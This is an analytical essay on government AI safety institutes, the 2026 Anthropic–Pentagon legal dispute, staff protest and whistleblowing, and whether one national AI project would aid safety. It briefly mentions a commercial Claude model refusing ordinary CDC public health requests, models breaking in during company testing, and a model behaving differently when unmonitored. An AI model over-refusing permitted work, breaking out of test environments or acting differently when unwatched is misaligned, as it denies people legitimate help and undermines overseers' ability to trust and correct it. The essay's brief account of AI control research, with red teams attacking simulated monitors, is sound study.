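No law guarantees the institute access to models, so its access depends on goodwill. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading labs had not let it test their models before release, although politicians had announced such testing at a summit the previous November. Access has improved a great deal since then, but the institute tests mostly American models, so the unpublished US testing framework could still restrict its access.

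### Geoffrey Irving's two years at UK AISI

Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024 as a research director and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 essay on his personal website, he writes that he had expected to give up technical safety research to advise policymakers. He thought most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have larger experiments and better access to models.

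He now calls that "a bad take". He says some research is still easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the inner workings of the newest models, or full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But people at companies can easily come to believe this research is the most important kind. Irving thinks the companies' particular strengths, their culture and some groupthink have led their safety teams to try a fairly narrow range of strategies, and other organisations can try different ones.

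One of Irving's examples is AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. When UK AISI began studying control, no developer had such defences in place, so one team of its researchers simulated them and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. Irving doesn't say that UK AISI's work led to these monitors, but a government institute was at least studying the problem before the companies had defences.

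Irving also found that officials listened. Within days of his arrival, they asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. More recently, UK AISI's test results on Mythos attracted wide attention in the British government and abroad. Bureaucratic friction had in many ways decreased, because the institute gained more freedom by producing good results. Much of its influence, he writes, is "behind the scenes". That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

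Irving left UK AISI for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and plans to start a non-profit for alignment research. He calls UK AISI his favourite job so far, will continue to advise it and uses the essay to encourage people to apply for his old post, so he is unlikely to air serious complaints about it. But his claim that he had underestimated independent research is more credible than simple praise, because it means admitting a mistake about his own career.

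His essay is only partly an argument for working in government. He writes that some of UK AISI's work is good because it happens inside the government, and some because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A well-funded non-profit could offer much of the same independence and talent, though it might struggle to get early access to models or a minister's attention.

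The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, was more critical in 2024. It argued that voluntary testing could not assure the public that AI was safe, because companies decided what the government's safety institute could see and the safety institute could not block a release. It also pointed out that testing a model on its own reveals little about the harm a product might do in a hospital or a benefits office. It wanted the safety institute to work within a wider system of regulation backed by law.

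The two views are mostly compatible, because Irving is describing a good place to do research and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted protection for the public. Better access since 2024 has answered part of the criticism, but UK AISI still can't make a company fix anything. Even if Irving is right that its results influence ministers, they would need new powers to stop a company from releasing a model that UK AISI considered unsafe.

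### Comparison with a company's own safety team

Supporters of government safety institutes often say the institutes are more independent than a company's own safety team. The claim sounds obvious, since a company's leaders decide both when to launch a product and what the safety team is allowed to do.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a good example of the problem. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never got that much. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

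| Power | CAISI | UK AISI | Company safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study | Limited, with the White House helping to manage it | Fairly free within a remit set by ministers | Within the company's plans |
| Getting access to models | Several companies' models, by agreement | Several companies' models, by agreement | The fullest access, but only to its own company's models |
| Publishing | Methods, but not evaluations of frontier models | Often, though some results stay private | Only what the company allows |
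| Keeping staff and leaders | Poor record | Good record, but no legal protection | Depends on the company's leaders |
| Having findings acted on | Can advise but not compel | Can advise but not compel | Can get a model changed directly, unless executives overrule it |

UK AISI is more independent than a company's safety team in choosing what to study, publishing results, and keeping its staff and leaders. Its researchers don't have to justify their work by its value to a product, they can publish results that a company might prefer to keep quiet, and the institute has outlasted the government that created it. But it sees only what companies agree to show it. It is also less able to get its findings acted on, since a company's safety team can ask colleagues to retrain a model the same afternoon.

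In most respects, CAISI is no more independent than a company's safety team. Unlike a company's safety team, it has no commercial reason to hide a fault, and it can compare models from rival companies. But the White House helps to manage it and has stopped it from publishing evaluations, and its leaders have changed faster than those of many company teams. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. Both companies had commercial reasons to present these incidents carefully, but the public still learned more about them from the companies than from CAISI.

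Government testers can also face pressures unrelated to a company's profits. The US government buys frontier models, wants American companies to beat Chinese ones and has considered taking shares in AI companies. An official who wants the Pentagon to adopt a model quickly may dislike a bad test result as much as the company does.

Some of CAISI's problems would be fairly easy to fix by law. According to MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder to abolish, but it would not prevent a director from lasting only four days. Congress could also give the director a fixed term, require companies to provide access, and make CAISI publish its results unless an official explains in writing why they must stay secret. The publication requirement would probably help most, because an official who wanted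 to suppress an awkward finding would have to put their name to the decision.

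## When companies and their staff refuse military uses

CAISI can't make a company change its model, and companies have little control over what a government does with a model it has bought. They can write limits into the contract or refuse to sell. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, and the Pentagon responded by trying to exclude it from all defence work.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

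American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was one of the four companies with a July 2025 Pentagon contract. Its rules for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these rules and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

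In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

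The Pentagon also began to doubt that Anthropic would be a reliable supplier. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that this made the Pentagon wonder whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the ethics of the raid or about Claude's ability to do the job.

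On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label that bars a company's products from defence work on security grounds. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

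### Who should decide what is off limits

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts interpret them. Voters can remove a president who abuses those laws, but nobody outside Amodei's company can vote him out. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses that it disliked, the military's rules would depend on which software an officer was using. A company with many customers in one country might even forbid the use of its model against that country's government.

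The limits also drew a practical objection. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for the company to answer. A supplier's limits can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had made for ordinary public health reasons, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful uses creates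 uncertainty in military operations.

Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but it defended its two exceptions on different grounds. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Anthropic knew the model's failure modes better than anyone else. On surveillance, he argued that the law was out of date. American agencies can legally buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers, including phone location records. Until recently no agency had enough analysts to read it all, but AI could turn such records into a profile of almost everyone in the country, and a promise to obey the law would do little to prevent that.

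The argument from elected authority is weak against the first exception. An aircraft maker that tells the air force not to fly a plane above a certain height is reporting a fact about the plane, which doesn't usurp the air force's command. The argument is much stronger against the second exception, where Anthropic was substituting its own view of what the law should be for the law that Congress had passed. However, the executive branch's own lawyers, working in secret, often decide in practice whether a surveillance programme is lawful. A contract for "all lawful uses" therefore gives much of the decision to the president's appointees, and only indirectly to Congress. A statute on AI surveillance would be better than either a company's policy or an agency's legal opinion.

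Even if Hegseth was right about who should decide, it only follows that the Pentagon should be free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do that.

### The designation and the first rulings

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

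The Pentagon relied on two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | These things, or "manipulate" a product |
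| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked both the designation under the 2010 law and the president's government-wide ban. SiliconANGLE reported that she called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. The government appealed a week later, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026).

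The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 8 April, refusing to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly. By then, former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and Thayer had filed one for the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

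### The August and September rulings

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum by Michael. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company gave evidence that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government didn't rebut this. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining reason was that officials didn't trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

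MeriTalk notes that Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another supplier's product by lawful means, and that it also covered eight other agencies' orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that it didn't matter that Anthropic couldn't reach an installed model, because the Pentagon would need newer versions and Anthropic would shape those in training. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused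 a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI policy.

Both courts could be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree more directly about motive. Lin seems to have the stronger argument there, because Michael himself listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The majority could answer that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic over the contract term anyway.

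The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect safety work at every lab, because all of them use training to shape what their models will and won't do, and much alignment research aims to make that training more effective. If such training counts as manipulation whenever it denies the government a function it wants, the Pentagon could treat a well-documented safeguard as a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. The court's reading also gives companies a reason to hide their models' limits, because announcing them gives the Pentagon evidence to use against the company.

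### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

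Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. It can't use the 2010 designation or stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, a few weeks after Hegseth called the company a threat to national security.

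### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out what it called three red lines: the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. OpenAI also said that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

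The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than this summary suggests. It allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't restrict that use where none of them requires it. The Pentagon writes its own policy, and its main directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without banning such weapons. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood when it was signed. The published passage cites the directive by date when it discusses testing, but the clause about human control refers only to "Department policy", so a Pentagon lawyer might argue that later policy applies.

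After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement on 2 March that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, which was one of Anthropic's main concerns. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

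OpenAI's stronger claim is that it can enforce its limits on military use. It runs the models in the cloud and doesn't install them on drones or other devices, so it can keep and update its safety filters. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the military use the models, and cleared alignment researchers are to stay involved. Anthropic had promises from the Pentagon but no way to check whether the Pentagon kept them, so OpenAI's arrangement is an improvement.

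It is unclear how much of a breach these people and filters could detect. If an analyst asks a model to match a list of phones to a list of addresses, the request looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign spies or to people who attended a protest in Ohio. An engineer sitting beside the analyst might know the difference, but secrecy rules could prevent the engineer from telling anyone at OpenAI who lacked the right clearance, including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

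The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for fear that the company might interfere with Claude in wartime, but then signed with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over filters running between soldiers and the model. OpenAI has far more technical ability to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about whether a supplier would accept the principle of "all lawful purposes" than about the technical risk.

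### The May agreements and NSPM-11

In May, eight companies agreed to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models. Anthropic wasn't among them. The Pentagon described the purpose as lawful operational use, so the principle Anthropic had resisted became the normal basis for this work within about ten weeks.

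The list also weakens any single refusal, because an officer can switch suppliers if one objects to a use. Open models reduce a developer's power further, because the Pentagon can copy the weights, run them on its own computers and retrain them to remove the model's refusals. The developer then has no cloud filter to detect misuse.

In June the president used NSPM-11 to turn the lessons of the dispute into general rules. One bans companies from disabling or altering agencies' AI systems without approval. Under a second rule, which Crowell & Moring highlight, agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. Nguyen and Horowitz say this rule targets companies that repeatedly limit how the government may use their technology, and note that most observers see it as a response to Anthropic.

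Ending a contract is a much milder penalty than the one Hegseth imposed in February. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can reasonably leave. The word "pattern" also suggests that one disagreement shouldn't be enough. But the rule discourages safety staff from bringing up limits at all, since each objection could count towards a pattern.

The rule against disabling systems has a stronger justification, because soldiers may die if a model stops working during an operation. But the rule also removes a company's most effective response to a breach. Suppose OpenAI discovered that an agency was using its model to monitor journalists. OpenAI could complain, and it says it could terminate the contract, but switching the model off at once might break the government's rules. A company that wants to refuse a use must therefore refuse before it delivers the system.

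### Voice and exit

Executives make these decisions, but employees who disagree can leave, or stay and try to change the company. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers have the same options. After OpenAI announced its deal, enough people switched to Claude that it passed ChatGPT to top Apple's US app chart.

Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could easily leave, and few workers can find another job as easily as a frontier AI researcher. But when the most concerned people leave, the organisation loses the ones who would have complained. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping people in place long enough for their complaints to work.

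### Google and Project Maven

The most successful staff protest against military AI was at Google in 2018. The company had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google hadn't told most of its employees. When they found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

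In June 2018 Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The employees didn't get everything they wanted, because Google still allowed other military work, but few open letters achieve as much. It helped that the contract was small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and that Google was competing for researchers who could work almost anywhere.

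The effects faded. Other companies took over the work, and Maven became the targeting platform the military used in the Iran war. Google won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees over protests, including office sit-ins, against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025, citing global competition for AI leadership. In April 2026 several hundred employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, and within days Google was on the Pentagon's list of suppliers.

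The 2018 protest partly succeeded. Employees at a leading AI company won a public rule against building weapons, which lasted about seven years and presumably affected many smaller decisions that outsiders never heard about. But management could change the rule without asking the employees.

### The 2026 letter

As Hegseth's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Hundreds signed it, most of them from Google. The signers argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and asked their leaders to refuse together to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

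The letter was an attempt to solve a problem that makes most refusals by a single company ineffective. If only Anthropic refuses, the Pentagon loses little by going elsewhere, but it can't easily replace all the leading labs at once. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, then signed a separate agreement on the night the deadline passed.

The employees didn't get the united refusal they wanted, but they probably helped push OpenAI to address surveillance and autonomous weapons in public. The company strengthened its surveillance clause three days later. Customers and outside critics were pressing for the same change, so it is hard to tell how much the employees contributed. Some of them also filed their brief in Anthropic's case, but it did not persuade the D.C. Circuit.

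### Kalinowski's resignation and Barak's case for staying

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She later said her objection was mainly about governance, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. She also said she respected Altman and her colleagues.

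Her resignation made no visible difference to the agreement. The extra language had come five days before she left, and OpenAI responded to her departure by repeating that the deal offered a responsible path with clear red lines. But the public learned from her resignation that a senior employee with direct knowledge of the company thought the decision had been rushed. Being in charge of robots also made her a more credible critic of autonomous weapons than someone in chatbot sales would have been.

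Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, took the opposite course. He argued publicly that the industry should use the dispute to start treating government abuse of AI, including surveillance of a country's own people, as a catastrophic risk in its own right. He wanted labs to test their models for this risk and build safeguards against it, as they already do for biological weapons and cyberattacks. This gives safety staff a specific job inside the deal that critics outside the company couldn't do, because they can't see or change the filters.

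The weak point of this argument is that it depends on how much influence such people have. Hirschman discussed the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues gave them the role of official dissenter, listened politely and discounted what they said because it was predictable. An alignment researcher in a classified programme could end up in the same position. As a safeguard, the researcher could decide beforehand what evidence would show that staying was pointless, such as executives overruling a filter for the third time. Barak's proposal would be easier to judge if OpenAI published an evaluation for surveillance abuse as detailed as those it publishes for biological risks.

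### Asking the government to act

The largest staff letter of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", sought more government involvement of a particular kind rather than refusing military work. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it on 28 July, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Many people who distrust the Pentagon's plans for AI also think that companies can't slow down safely unless a government holds their rivals to the same rules.

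The letter had some powerful support. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. At the end of November Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This doesn't prove that the letter changed executives' minds, since some of them already held similar views. The government hadn't adopted the international effort by early December, and President Trump had said in November that he opposed robust regulation of AI.

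### The atomic scientists

Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar choice but had far less freedom. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would start a nuclear arms race. A panel of senior scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

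In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb effort, sent President Truman a petition with about 70 signatures. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. General Groves's staff held on to it, and it never reached Truman. The government kept it secret for more than a decade.

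Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He had joined because of the German effort. Officials let him go on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his departure couldn't influence them. Kalinowski, by contrast, could explain hers publicly the same day.

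None of the three prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. The scientists had more success once the project was public, when they lobbied Congress in late 1945 and 1946 and helped put atomic energy under a civilian commission. This suggests that the success of dissent in secret programmes depends heavily on whether it reaches anyone with power other than those running the programme. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

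### What protects a whistleblower

US law gives some protection to people who report wrongdoing, as opposed to those who object to a policy. How much protection they get depends on where they work and whom they tell.

| Workplace | Whom the law lets a worker tell | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in California | Managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities | The AI law covers mainly safety staff and excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
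| Company working on a Pentagon contract | Managers, Congress, inspectors general and contract officials | Doesn't cover telling the press |
| Civilian agency | Almost anyone, including reporters, unless a statute or classification forbids it | Companies' trade secrets usually have to stay secret |
| Classified work | Inspectors general, some members of Congress and other approved channels | Courts offer little help, and telling the press can be a crime |

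California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. An OpenAI researcher who reports that a model could help a terrorist make a virus is covered, but she may have to rely on another law if she reports that a lawful military use of the same model could kill hundreds of civilians by mistake.

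Federal law on defence contractors could fill part of that gap. It forbids reprisals against employees who report gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, violations of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Private agreements can still discourage employees from speaking up. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

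Civil servants have broader rights on paper. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to save money by taking marshals off long flights during a hijacking alert. The agency dismissed him for breaking its rules on sensitive information. He didn't win his case until 2015, nine years after his dismissal, when the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's own rules can't override the protection Congress gave to whistleblowers. By the same reasoning, the order to stop publishing CAISI's evaluations wouldn't by itself make it unlawful for an employee to reveal that a model was dangerous. But a separate criminal law forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authority, and a detailed evaluation would probably contain some.

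Employees who raise concerns have the least protection in classified work. An NSA employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, through approved channels, to the congressional intelligence committees, and the law forbids reprisals. But these channels depend on the independence of the people who run them, and President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Courts generally won't review whether an agency was right to revoke a security clearance, and an employee who loses it can't do the job. In Britain, the law that protects whistleblowers doesn't cover disclosures that break the Official Secrets Act, which has no public-interest defence.

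Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, raised concerns about waste and surveillance with inspectors general and Congress before he contacted a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 but dropped those charges the following year. He pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour for misusing a computer, but by then he had lost his career.

Most of these laws protect people who report illegality, serious mismanagement or danger, but generally not an employee who refuses a lawful assignment on grounds of conscience. Much of what Anthropic and employees of its rivals objected to in 2026 therefore falls outside them, because the complaint about surveillance was that the law allowed too much. An engineer who shares that view can ask for a transfer or resign, but if she refuses to do the work, her employer can legally dismiss her.

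## Whether one government-led project would help safety research

Some people who worry about AI safety want the government to put all of the country's frontier AI work into a single project, and others fear this. An engineer who resigns from one frontier lab can usually find work at another, but she would lose that option if there were only one project.

A centralised project here means one government-directed programme that does all or nearly all of a country's frontier training. Whoever formally owns it, officials decide which models to train. They could buy the data centres or hire the labs as contractors. Under regulation, several developers go on competing but follow common rules. In a multinational project, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines separately, several governments share control. Whether a centralised project would make AI safer is a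 separate question from whether the United States will ever have one.

The argument that it would has four premises:

1. With fewer competitors, developers would be in less of a hurry.
2. A project with a lead over its rivals could spend that lead on safety.
3. One project would be easier to protect from thieves than several.
4. Safety researchers and computing power would do more good in one place.

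### Fewer competitors and less haste

When American labs race to release a model, each has a reason to cut its safety tests short, and a single project would have no domestic rival to beat. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from a non-profit that studies the effects of very advanced AI, accepts this but argues that the benefit is probably smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other. Regulation can also slow separate labs without changing who is ahead, for example by requiring a month of testing from all of them. And competition has some good effects, since labs look for faults in each other's models and publish safety work to seem more responsible than their rivals.

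Another argument for a single project is that every developer of very capable AI adds another chance of something going badly wrong. Suppose each of three labs has a 5 percent chance of losing control of a model. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses control is about 14 percent. A single project would then be safer unless merging the labs raised its risk above 14 percent. But the labs train their models in similar ways, so a method that fails at one would probably fail at the others. The combined risk is therefore between 5 and 14 percent, so a merger would reduce it by less than the independent case suggests.

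It is much less clear that merging American labs would slow a race with China. Forethought points out that a country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down later, so speeding up early might reduce racing overall. Pooling the labs' chips could produce that lead, but China might merge its own labs in response. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and a merger saves it four months. The lead grows to 16 months if China carries on as before, but shrinks to ten if China also merges its labs and saves six months. Bureaucracy could also cancel out the American gain, and some people favour centralisation because they expect it to slow the work down.

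A project that the government had promoted to voters as a way to beat China would also be politically hard to pause. Anthropic's leaders could delay a training run on their own, as they did in November, but an official who proposed the same delay for a national project would have to justify to Congress giving China extra time.

### Whether a military sponsor would spend its lead on caution

A lead over rivals helps safety only if whoever holds it decides to use it to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States built the bomb largely for fear that Germany would build one first, but the work didn't slow down after the project's leaders learned that Germany had given up. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed the lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely.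 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists secrecy among the main causes of several Cold War panics, including the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

The wartime case may exaggerate the problem, because in 1945 every month of delay cost lives. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Other government programmes have been more careful. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, although it was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon. The US Navy has run reactors in submarines since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident. But NASA stopped after a visible disaster, and a reactor accident would kill the Navy's own sailors. A misaligned model might cause harm without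 warning, and most of the people harmed might be outside the project.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises a further problem about why the sponsor wants a lead. In the "US National Project" it describes, the government races to build AI far smarter than experts and may use it to gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. A sponsor with that aim has a strong reason to use a lead to get further ahead. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to escape human control unless the field learns much more first. They think it may be much safer to aim for one specific strategic capability, which might need less intelligent AI.

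A military sponsor would probably be careful about anything that could leak its secrets or hurt its own forces. It would be less willing to give a researcher six months to find out why a model that had passed every test behaved slightly differently when unmonitored.

### Whether one project is easier to protect

If three labs each guard their own model weights, a thief needs to get past the security of only one. A single project would have fewer weak points and more help from the government. However, its model would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might try harder and start sooner. Forethought concludes that centralisation would do more to keep weights away from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

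The government could also protect several labs, by providing the security or by setting a standard that they had to meet. Researchers would face similar restrictions in either case. Belfield says protection against a hostile state could involve small windowless rooms, no personal devices, no Slack or Zoom, and needing permission to attend a conference abroad. He expects such rules to slow research and drive people away. Security is therefore a good reason for the government to help labs, but a weaker reason to merge them.

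### Three labs become one

Suppose the government merges three labs with 100 safety researchers each into one body with 300.

The largest possible gain is in computing power. Suppose three labs each have 100 units of it, and each uses 60 to develop its next model, 30 to serve customers and 10 for safety research. Together they spend 180 units developing three similar models. If the merged project develops only one model of that size, it frees 120 units, which could raise the total for safety research from 30 units to 150. But the project could also spend the full 180 on a much larger model, which would leave safety researchers with the same 30 units to study a more powerful system.

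All 300 researchers could also study the internals of the best model, which at most 100 could do before. But they would have only one frontier model to study. If three separately trained models all hide their mistakes, the cause is probably something the labs' training methods share. With only one model, it is harder to tell whether a problem is general or an accident of one training run.

A single project would probably reduce the variety of safety methods. Suppose any given lab has a one in three chance of funding a researcher's unusual idea. If three labs decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 70 percent, compared with 33 percent if there is only one employer. The real difference is smaller because leaders of rival labs often think alike, and UK AISI's Geoffrey Irving found that the companies' range of strategies was already fairly narrow. Hastings-Woodhouse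 would give every safety agenda its own team, since nobody knows which will work. That would help, but someone would still have to decide which agendas deserved a team, and researchers who were turned down would have nowhere else to take their ideas.

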